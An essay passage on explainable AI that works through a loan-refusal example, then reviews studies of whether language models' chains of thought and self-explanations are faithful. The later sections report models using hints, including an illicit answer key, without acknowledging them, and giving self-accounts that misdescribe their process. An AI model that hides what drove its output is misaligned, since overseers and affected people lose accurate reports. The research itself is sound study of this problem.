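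Which letter the applicant gets can depend on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input usually varies between people. Suppose that on this scale the extra 22,500 of income comes to 1.5 units and removing a missed payment comes to two. The formula doesn't determine how far apart two postcodes are. If the lender treats a change of postcode as one unit, the method returns the postcode letter, but at two units it returns the income letter. Wachter and colleagues also suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help our applicant, though the lender would still have to decide which ones to include.

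### Dividing up the score

Feature attributions look more complete, because they give every input a share of the credit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which calculates these shares using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit within a group. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the profit they add when they arrive, averaged over every order in which the staff could arrive.

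In the loan case, the inputs take the place of the employees. An input that has "arrived" has our applicant's value. One that has not yet arrived has the value of some other applicant, called the baseline. The share of input i is then:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not include i. There are n inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have arrived. The second bracket is the change in score when i joins the group. The first is the chance that exactly the inputs in S arrive before i, if all orders are equally likely.

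Take as the baseline an applicant with an income of 50,000, no missed payment and no flag, who scores 20. Lowering the income to 40,000 takes off four points, adding the missed payment takes off six and adding the flag takes off nine, which brings the score down to 1. The lender's formula only adds and subtracts, so these changes are the same in every order and the averaging makes no difference. Other baselines give other shares:

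| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Income | Missed payment | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 50,000, no missed payment, no flag | 20 | −4 | −6 | −9 | −19 |
| Income 50,000, no missed payment, flagged | 11 | −4 | −6 | 0 | −10 |
| No income, no missed payment, no flag | 0 | +16 | −6 | −9 | +1 |

Every figure in the table is correct. The first two baseline applicants both got the loan, but the second lives in a flagged postcode, as our applicant does, so the postcode cannot explain any of the difference between our applicant and the second. A lender could attach the second row to a letter that names the missed payment as the largest factor. In the third row, income counts in the applicant's favour. The figures in that row can be read directly from the formula, but they too depend on a comparison, in this case with somebody who earns nothing.

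A baseline of zeros can also be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues show this with a model that predicts from height, weight and gender. If its developers record men as 0, being male gets a share of zero. If they record men as 1 and adjust the model to keep every prediction the same, being male gets −10. The lender could likewise record unflagged postcodes as 1 and flagged ones as 0, then add nine points for a 1 and subtract nine from everybody. No decision would change, but measured against zeros, the postcode's share in our applicant's score would go from −9 to 0.

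The lender must also choose whether to explain the score or the decision. Suppose it uses the first baseline again but records only "yes" for a score of at least 10 and "no" for anything lower. The three inputs can be added in six orders. The decision changes from yes to no when the postcode flag is added in four of them, when income is added in one, and when the missed payment is added in one. The postcode flag therefore accounts for two thirds of the refusal, and income and the missed payment for a sixth each, even though the missed payment lowered the score more than income did.

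Lundberg and Lee supported SHAP with a proof that only one way of dividing the credit has a certain set of desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that the proof does not settle what it means for an input to be absent. Researchers define absence in several ways, which can give very different results. One way is to replace the absent inputs by averaging over people in the data who match the applicant on the inputs that are present. This can give credit to an input the model never uses. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model squares one number and ignores another. If both numbers take values that occur nowhere else in the data, the method gives each half the credit. The two researchers also trained a model that predicted the progress of diabetes from only three of ten measurements, and the method gave non-zero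 credit to the other seven.

This version could support the credit-history letter. If the lender's files record how long people have been borrowing, and people with short histories tend to live in flagged postcodes, the method may give the short history a share in the refusal. That share would reflect what someone could guess from the applicant's history, and anyone who took it to show that the formula used the history would be misled. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the baseline version, which gives unused inputs a share of zero.

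Researchers still have to choose a baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to networks that solve physical equations, advises them to report the baseline with the attribution, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. In its comparison of two baselines on two problems, the choice made little difference to the results of faithfulness tests. Such tests may therefore not help anyone choose between the rows of the table.

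### Approximations near one applicant

LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to a model's outputs for altered copies of an input, answers yet another question. It looks for the simple model g that makes this total smallest:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L is the error in g's approximation of the real model f on the altered copies. The weight π is larger for copies close to the original, and Ω penalizes complexity.

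LIME would give income a weight of 4 in the lender's score, meaning that each extra 10,000 adds four points. The attribution in the third row of the table gives income 16. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) similarly compare methods that measure how sensitive an output is to each input with methods that divide the output among the inputs. They argue that the two kinds of method have different goals, so researchers should not rank them on one scale.

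LIME's result also depends on how similar the copies are to the applicant. Suppose the lender's network takes off six points for a missed payment if the applicant earns less than 50,000, and two points otherwise. If LIME uses only copies with incomes close to 40,000, it will report −6. If it uses copies with a wide range of incomes, it will report something in between, perhaps −4. That is a fair average over many applicants, but no applicant loses four points for a missed payment. The lender can reasonably report −4 as an average over a stated range of incomes, but should not tell our applicant that the missed payment lowered the score by four points.

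### Is it enough to get the behaviour right?

Counterfactuals, baseline Shapley values and LIME come from running the model on altered inputs, so they describe its behaviour and would give the same results if the lender replaced the formula with a table of its answers. *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, bases its account of explanation mainly on behaviour. The idea comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", meaning right about everything we can observe. On this view, a physicist can accept and use a theory about electrons without believing that electrons exist.

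Müller and colleagues treat an opaque model as a scientist treats nature. A theory of the model has to fit every output anyone has observed, predict new outputs well enough for its users, and allow revision when it fails. If several theories do all this, users may choose whichever suits them best, for example the shortest. Van Fraassen calls such advantages pragmatic virtues. Müller and colleagues also wrote a program that builds theories out of boxes, which are ranges of input values that lead to the same output. One box for our lender might predict refusal for applicants with an income from 35,000 to 45,000, one missed payment and a flagged postcode. If one of them got a loan, the program would break up the box and try to build smaller ones that fit.

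This gives the recipient's preferences a sensible role, which is to choose only among explanations that are already right about the system's behaviour. The credit-history letter is wrong about that behaviour, because the system also refuses applicants who have borrowed for decades but otherwise resemble ours. The income and postcode letters are both right about it, so it is reasonable to ask which one the applicant would prefer.

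Müller and colleagues also consider how the model reaches its outputs. They distinguish external fidelity, matching the model's outputs, from internal fidelity, matching them in a way that reflects how the model gets there. They accept that a simple decision tree could have external fidelity without internal fidelity. To improve internal fidelity, their program builds boxes only from the inputs that an attribution method marks as important. But attributions also depend on choices, as the three baselines showed, and many only summarise the model's behaviour. The boxes therefore can't be any closer to the model's internal process than the attributions are.

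The distance letter replaces the flag with "lives more than ten kilometres from a branch". It matches every current decision, so observing those decisions can't show that it is wrong. Someone who knows the formula's inputs can reject it immediately because distance is not one of them, even without knowing how the formula combines them. An explanation that is true of a system's behaviour should therefore describe how the output depends on the inputs the system actually receives, and whoever checks it has to know what those inputs are.

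Sometimes people need to know the mechanism as well. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, give an example from medicine. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured scurvy, and from 1797 the British navy gave them to all its sailors. But for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed, because the navy boiled the juice, stored it in copper tubes, or used West Indian limes instead. Scientists could explain these failures only after they identified vitamin C. Lind's discovery was true, but it didn't show when the remedy would fail. An account of a model's behaviour has the same weakness if the lender later changes its data or its customers.

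Researchers can learn a lot about a model without knowing its mechanism. Boge and Mosig describe how particle physicists found out what a network had learned from collision data. When they added certain physical quantities to the data, the network hardly improved, and when they removed all information about those quantities, its performance collapsed. The network had evidently been using that information, but the experiments did not show how the network stored or calculated it.

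We also cannot infer a system's mechanism from its behaviour. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small networks trained to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even. All 30 were right every time. To find the smallest set of units that carried the answer in each network, the researchers copied the units' values from one input to another and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

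### What philosophers count as an explanation

Philosophers of science disagree about what an explanation is, and their disagreement might seem to match the one between the truth and plausibility readings. Carl Craver has defended an ontic account, on which the explanation of an event is whatever in the world produced it, such as a mechanism, and a text only describes that explanation. William Bechtel and others have defended an epistemic account, on which the explanation is the description or argument through which people come to understand the event.

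On the ontic account, our applicant's explanation was in the lender's computer before anybody wrote a letter. The postcode letter describes part of that explanation, and the credit-history letter describes none of it. On the epistemic account, the letters are candidate explanations, and the formula letter may not explain anything to an applicant who can't read it. But people who hold the epistemic account can still require the description to be accurate, and most do. The epistemic account is therefore compatible with the truth reading, although under it truth alone may not be enough.

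In AI, the clearest supporters of the ontic account work in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out in detail what the parts of a neural network do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as producing explanations that are ontic, causal, about the model itself and open to refutation. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so it makes sense to ask how well an explanation fits a model. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), adds that a good explanation also helps the listener understand. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, treats factivity and understanding as criteria that people can assess independently. This separation is probably the most useful result of the dispute for our purposes, because it means that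 no amount of understanding can make up for a false statement.

Yao is also a pluralist and thinks "explanation" covers several things that cannot replace one another. A request for an explanation may be about how the model works inside, why it gave one output, how it generally behaves, or why anyone is using it. Yao identifies each kind by what people could change if they had it. In the loan case, an engineer who knows the formula can correct a mistake in it, while an applicant who knows the effect of the flag can look for a house elsewhere. A manager who knows why the lender uses a score can decide to stop using one.

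Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, defend a similar pluralism. They quote van Fraassen's view that an explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, because what people request differs from one context to another. This pluralism allows for more questions, but an explanation must still answer one of them correctly. The credit-history letter doesn't correctly answer any question about how the formula produced the refusal.

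### How researchers test for faithfulness

Researchers usually can't check directly whether an explanation of a large network is faithful, because they don't know how the network actually works. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, each of which gives some evidence but can't replace the others.

In a deletion test, researchers remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes as much as it should. The test is good at catching plainly false explanations. If the lender removes the applicant's credit history from the file, the score stays at 1, so the credit-history letter fails. If the lender removes the flag, the refusal becomes a loan, so the postcode letter passes. With images, researchers cover pixels, starting with those the explanation ranks as most important, and measure how quickly the network's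 accuracy falls.

Wang and Wang ran this test on Grad-CAM, a popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a network, and compared it with a random ranking of the pixels. Accuracy fell faster with the random ranking, so by this test it was the better explanation, which is absurd. A likely reason is that covering pixels all over an image produces something unlike any picture the network was trained on, so the network fails whether or not those pixels were important. Researchers can retrain the network on damaged pictures, but then they are testing a different network from the one they wanted to explain.

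Deletion tests also share a problem with Shapley values, because anyone who removes an input has to put something in its place. An attribution that uses a black pixel as its baseline has an advantage in a test that covers pixels in black. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that people can raise scores on two common measures of this kind without changing the model's predictions or the explanations.

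Another test is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained numbers inside image networks with random ones. A faithful explanation should change, since the network no longer works in the same way, but some popular methods produced almost the same highlights as before. They had mostly been tracing the edges of objects, which look the same whatever the network does. In the loan case, if we replaced the weights 4, −6 and −9 with random numbers, software that had learned to write refusal letters from old examples would still cite short credit histories. The test is good at exposing methods whose output doesn't depend on the model, but a method can respond to every change in the model and still describe it wrongly.

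Researchers can also compare methods with one another. Schuster and Boge argue that agreement between different methods is a reason to trust an explanation, just as scientists trust a measurement more if several instruments give the same result. They add that the methods can all agree and all be wrong, so each should first give consistent results across related cases. The methods should also be independent, which is less common than it seems. For example, one popular way to estimate Shapley values fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs for altered inputs, much as LIME does.

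Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. Krishna, Han and colleagues found that it is common. Methods that disagree can't all be right if they answer the same question. But the first two rows of our table differ on the postcode and are both right, because they compare the applicant with different people. Researchers should check that the methods were answering the same question before concluding that one has failed.

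Tests of simulatability, in which people use an explanation to predict new outputs, check only behaviour, so the distance letter passes them.

Agreement with human judgement does not test faithfulness, although researchers have often used it that way. In the "pointing game", for example, a method scores a point if the pixel it ranks highest lies on the object that people say is in the picture. Wang and Wang show how this test can fail, using a model simple enough that they knew how it worked. It recognised handwritten digits by adding up weighted pixels. They changed it so that the pixel in the top left corner added the same large amount to every digit's score, which left the ranking of the digits and the model's accuracy of 79.51% unchanged. A correct explanation now had to rank the corner pixel highest, which was not on the digit, so its score in the pointing game fell from 100% to zero.

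They also took a network with random, untrained weights and changed the images in ways people could not see. The network then classified 99.96% of them correctly, compared with 0.1% before. Grad-CAM's highlights for these images did not fall neatly on the objects, and a human judge would call them poor. But the network had learned nothing about objects, so neat highlights would have been false. A faithful explanation gets low marks from human judges when a model decides in a way people would not, which is when people most need to know how it decides.

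### Does a network have one true mechanism?

Recent work on mechanistic interpretability gives reasons to doubt that researchers could avoid these choices and find a single answer by looking inside the system instead of describing it from outside. Much of this work concerns circuits, which are parts of a network that can do a particular task when the rest is switched off.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three units each, and its task was to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. Several sequences of simple logical steps can do this. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out both, or look separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". Méloux and colleagues found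 85 circuits that did the task perfectly, and each could be read as logical steps in an average of about 536 different ways. They also took two particular sequences of steps and found perfect matches for both in the network. In further experiments with larger networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in those with five units per layer.

The income and postcode letters answer different questions and can both be true. Méloux and colleagues instead looked for explanations that answer the same question in the same format but disagree about which steps the network takes. Anyone can list every multiplication the network performs, but the usual criteria do not determine which simpler procedure that arithmetic amounts to. Some of the 45,000 or so explanations may be equally good descriptions of one calculation, and others may have passed only because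 the criteria are too easy to satisfy.

Language models are too large for anyone to try every circuit, but researchers have found clear counterexamples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an early language model, on a standard task. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". They found one circuit, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with 96 in common. Each circuit got every example right with the rest of the model switched off. When the researchers switched off either circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly chance. By the usual standards, each circuit looked like the mechanism for the task.

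Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a model normally does one task in several ways at once. Their results are compatible with that, but a circuit's success alone does not prove it. If a lender has two clerks who can each apply the formula alone, we cannot tell from that which of them handled our application. Switching off the rest of a model shows what a part can do in unusual conditions, but the intact model may work differently.

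Other researchers think the differences between circuits can be superficial. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task in which the model copies a sequence, varying only how common the words in the sequence were. The circuits looked different, as though the models used separate mechanisms for common and rare words. But connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits gave at least 99% of the full performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished them. They conclude that structural differences alone don't show that the mechanisms differ.

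In a preprint, Mahale argues that this does not account for all the variation. Mahale considers two competent analysts who examine the same model with the same software but choose different reasonable settings. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 and the "Mary and John" task, and summarized each resulting circuit in a short statement about where in the model the work happens and how many parts it involves. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit. Among those that did, two chosen at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the work in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. The circuits also behaved differently from one another, so the statements were not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

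The 73% figure makes the results look worse than they are. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the statements about location, the figure fell to 27%, against 38% for circuits chosen at random, so the method was detecting something. Mahale studied one small model and one task, while Makou and colleagues studied a different task and varied the inputs instead of the settings, so they could both be right. Neither study supports the idea that an analyst who finds one circuit has found the mechanism.

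The choice of comparison matters inside the model too. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, identified 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. This is the usual evidence that a group of neurons matters. But when Yavuz instead gave the neurons the values they had taken on other questions about capitals, the answer hardly changed, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on these neurons, but they did not seem to carry information about any particular capital. The two baselines, zero and the value from another question, support different explanations, much as the flagged and unflagged applicants did.

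Yavuz also found 28 cases in which changing a group of 12 neurons altered the model's answer to a two-step riddle. In 17 of them, the group contained two smaller sets with no neurons in common, either of which was enough by itself. An explanation that named just one set as "the neurons responsible" would leave out the other, like a letter that mentions only income or only the postcode.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be the only one if it lets people predict and control a model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. This view is reasonable where the explanations agree on everything people might want to do with them, but it does not help an inspector who wants to remove one part of a model and has two incompatible accounts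 of what that part does. For such purposes, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

### Choosing among true explanations

The view that an explanation must be true of the system withstands most of these objections, though in a modified form. The refusal has many true explanations, but the credit-history letter is still false, because length of credit history has a share of zero against any of the three baselines and LIME applied to the formula would give it no weight.

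On the truth reading, a figure on its own is not an explanation. If an applicant would have got the loan had their postcode not been flagged, it is false to tell them "Your postcode made no difference", but true to say that it made no difference to how they compare with a successful applicant from another flagged area. Anyone who reports a share should therefore state what the comparison was and whether the share is of the score or of the decision. Anyone who reports a circuit should also state how they switched off the rest of the model. This would take very little effort and would let others check the result.

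Labelling explanations honestly does not settle which comparison to use, and people can select post hoc explanations that make a discriminatory model look fair. The recipient's question can help determine the comparison. If our applicant asks why the neighbour got the loan, the right baseline is the neighbour, who differs only in the postcode. The shares are then zero for income, zero for the missed payment and −9 for the postcode. If the applicant asks only "Why did you refuse me?", somebody has to choose the comparison. A lender can then leave out the postcode without stating anything false by comparing the applicant with successful applicants from flagged areas.

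## Do language models describe their own processes accurately?

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given the applicant's file, the model outputs "refuse". The lender can then ask the model why, which seems to remove the need for a baseline or a separate explanation method. The model will immediately produce a fluent reply at whatever length the applicant prefers.

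A self-explanation is a language model's statement of why it gave an output. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is the text of intermediate reasoning before the answer. Companies have trained recent models, often called reasoning models, to write very long chains of thought. Users may see these in full, in summary or not at all.

A language model's fluent explanation of its own behaviour is easy to mistake for a faithful one, but nothing in its training guarantees that the explanation matches the process that produced the behaviour. Training favours plausible explanations, because the model learns from human writing what an explanation of a refusal usually looks like and is later rewarded for responses that people rate highly.

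Unlike an explanation written afterwards, a chain of thought can help produce the answer as well as describe how the model reached it, because the model generates its answer partly from the text it has already written. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested how much the chain of thought contributes by cutting it short or adding mistakes to it, then checking whether Claude models changed their answers. The effect varied a good deal from task to task.

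### The hint experiment

Researchers who don't know how a model reached its answer can plant a cause themselves and see whether the model's account includes it. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
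4. Check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

If the model switched its answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint is unfaithful, at least by omission. In the same way, if two applications differed only in the postcode and our lender's model granted one and refused the other, reasoning that discussed only the missed payment would leave out the postcode, which decided the outcome.

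Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they showed a model sample questions whose right answer was always the same option. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. These cues shifted the models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought rarely mentioned the cues and gave other reasons.

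Those models came before today's reasoning models, which write long chains of thought but still often leave out the hints they use. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with six kinds of hint. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion. Others would worry anyone overseeing the model, such as a message that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When the researchers rewarded models for using hints during training, the models used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

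In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 498 questions included 300 from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 runs, the model switched to the answer suggested by one of the five hints that added text to the question. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each chain of thought gave the hint as a reason.

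By this measure, models gave the hint as a reason in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted it poorly. Two models with 32 billion parameters each (the internal numbers adjusted during training) differed by almost 25 percentage points. The kind of hint mattered more. Models gave the hint as a reason in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from an illicitly obtained answer key, but in only 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion. The rate was 35.5% when the hint was a statement that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

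### What reaches the user

A lender would send applicants the model's final answer but probably not its chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases in which a model had given the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and searched both the chain of thought and the final answer for words related to the hint.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
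|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The most extreme case was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The words appeared in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers.

These counts can't show that the models know about the hint and hold it back, though the paper's title suggests they do. Answers are much shorter than chains of thought, so they leave most things out. Young's list also included ordinary words such as "source", "evaluation" and "consistent", which can easily appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Young does not think the models intend to deceive, and suggests that training that rewards only the final answer may have produced the gap. People who read only the answer would still miss a great deal. For example, an applicant could receive a letter about the missed payment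 while the lender's records contained several paragraphs about the postcode.

### Mentioning a cause and depending on it

Several of these studies tested DeepSeek-R1 and got very different results. Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that it described the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave it 445 logic puzzles, some with helpful hints and some with misleading ones. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, reported two figures for the same set of the model's answers.

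| Study | Hint | How often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Six kinds | 39% |
| *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* | A professor's opinion | 59% |
| Young, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Five kinds | 74.8% |
| Young, judged by word patterns, then other models | The same five kinds | 94.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Harmful | 94.6% |
| Cornish and Rogers | Helpful | Under 2% |

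The last two rows may differ partly because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to deal with the conflict, while a helpful hint agrees with the working and raises no difficulty to write about. The model may also have been able to solve the puzzle without the helpful hint, in which case not mentioning it isn't necessarily an omission. Even so, a test with only harmful hints would have made DeepSeek-R1 look very reliable at reporting what influenced it.

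The first four rows differ in the wording of the hints, perhaps in the model version, and in how researchers decided what counted as an acknowledgement. Young isolated this last difference by running three classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) on the same 10,276 chains of thought. A list of 38 word patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models also examined the cases the patterns had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case by itself, found one in 69.7%.

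The disagreement was largest for the professor's opinion, where the combined method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Claude in 53.9%. Only the combined method counted 883 of these cases as faithful, and only Claude counted another two. The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first under the combined method and seventh under Claude.

The main reason is that a chain of thought can mention a cause without presenting it as one. Suppose a model writes, "The professor thinks it's B, but I should work this out myself," and then works its way to B. A search for word patterns will match "professor" and count the text as faithful. A judge who asks whether the stated reasoning depends on the professor's opinion should not. Similarly, our lender's model might list the postcode among the facts in the file and then refuse the loan "because of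 the missed payment". The applicant would learn that the model had read the postcode, but would probably conclude that it hadn't affected the decision.

The truth reading needs the stricter standard, since the applicant asked what led to the refusal. But the 69.7% figure may not be correct, because Claude is a language model interpreting another model's text, and Young did not check its verdicts against cases labelled by people. Some of the models may also have switched answers by accident, since almost any change to a prompt can change the answer. Young sensibly recommends that researchers report a range of rates from several classifiers. The finding of omissions doesn't depend on which method is used, because even the most generous one found no acknowledgement in about one case in six.

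### How a model adds 36 and 59

The hint experiment mostly reveals omissions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a self-explanation that described the wrong process altogether. The researchers traced which internal parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku were active, and what those parts influenced, while the model answered "What is 36 + 59?"

The model used two paths at the same time. One estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Together, the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

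The model's explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the way the model added. The model seems to have learned to do sums by getting answers right, and separately learned to describe them from people's explanations of their own methods. The shoppers similarly explained their choice of stockings by a general theory of what makes stockings good.

The case is limited evidence because it concerns one model, and the researchers' account is also an approximation, since their tracing method uses a simplified substitute for parts of the network. But tests of behaviour alone would not have exposed the mistake, because both descriptions predict the answer 95.

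In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez and colleagues (2025) expect a chain of thought to leave out or rearrange much of what happened in the language model, because the model carries out many calculations in parallel while the text presents one step after another. About a quarter of the 1,000 recent papers they examined on chains of thought treated them as a way of interpreting the model. They would still use chains of thought for communication, but would accept one as an explanation only if somebody had checked it against the causes of the output.

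### Explanations that help others predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, think the usual tests make self-explanations look worse than they are. Hint experiments look only for failures. They also work only when hints can mislead a model, which happens less often with newer models. If no model takes the hint, the experiment can't show whether the models' explanations are faithful.

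Mayne and colleagues measure simulatability instead. They give a model a case, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and record its answer and its explanation. They then choose a similar case. A second model, the predictor, sees the first answer and has to guess how the first model will answer the new case. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

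NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

If predictors get 80 of 100 cases right without explanations and 86 with them, the explanations have corrected six of the 20 mistakes, so the NSG is 30%. Explanations that made prediction perfect would score 100%, useless ones zero, and misleading ones less than zero.

The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven public datasets on subjects such as diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees who might leave their jobs, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Earlier researchers had often created test cases by inserting random words or having a language model rewrite the question, which can produce medically implausible patients. Mayne and colleagues mostly used pairs of real records that differed in at most two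 details.

Every model's explanations helped the predictors. The NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations helped most with diabetes (42.8%) and least with moral dilemmas (6.0%).

Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men, although the principle it had stated would have kept it going straight both times.

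Mayne and colleagues found little sign of a general pattern of hidden preferences about sex, although this case looks like one. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex or race did. The researchers conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the factors that matter to a task. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 35.6%, well below the 77.8% that a predictor would have scored by always knowing the model's most likely answer. Even that predictor would have fallen short of 100% because the model's answers were inconsistent.

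### Do models know something about themselves?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The self-explanations helped slightly more in all five families. For the GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. For Gemma 3, where the difference was smallest, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. Gemma 3's advantage couldn't have come from summarising a chain of thought, because it doesn't write one first.

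The difference is consistent enough to take seriously, but even for GPT-5, explanations from other models gave nearly nine tenths of the benefit. A model also doesn't need to observe its own process to have this advantage. If it has learned to treat chest pain as the main sign of heart disease, it will probably mention chest pain when it explains one diagnosis and rely on chest pain when it makes the next. Its explanation would then predict its behaviour better than another model's could, because the same association shaped both. A model can have general knowledge of a subject, such as the school method of addition, and still describe its own calculation wrongly.

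The predictors in that study were language models too. Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. The volunteers predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

The explanations made participants much more confident but barely more accurate. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct predictions in 700 and could easily be chance. Some participants did worse with the explanations. One noticed that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that was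 persuasive but did not reveal what would determine the next answer.

Language models doing the same task gained far more, an average of 15 to 32 percentage points depending on the model and the type of explanation. They agreed with the human participants only about 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers. An explanation that helps a language model make predictions may therefore do little to help an applicant. The human study, with 28 participants and one rather old model, is too small to show that self-explanations don't help people, but it is a good reason not to assume they do.

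### How a report can omit the cause and still be useful

The hint experiments and the prediction experiments seem to conflict because they count different cases. Suppose the lender's language model behaves exactly like the original formula. Its explanations give the right pass mark and the right weights for income and missed payments, but never mention the postcode. Of 100 applicants, 20 live in flagged postcodes. The flag takes nine points off each of their scores, which changes the decision only for the eight who had at least 10 but less than 19 points before the deduction.

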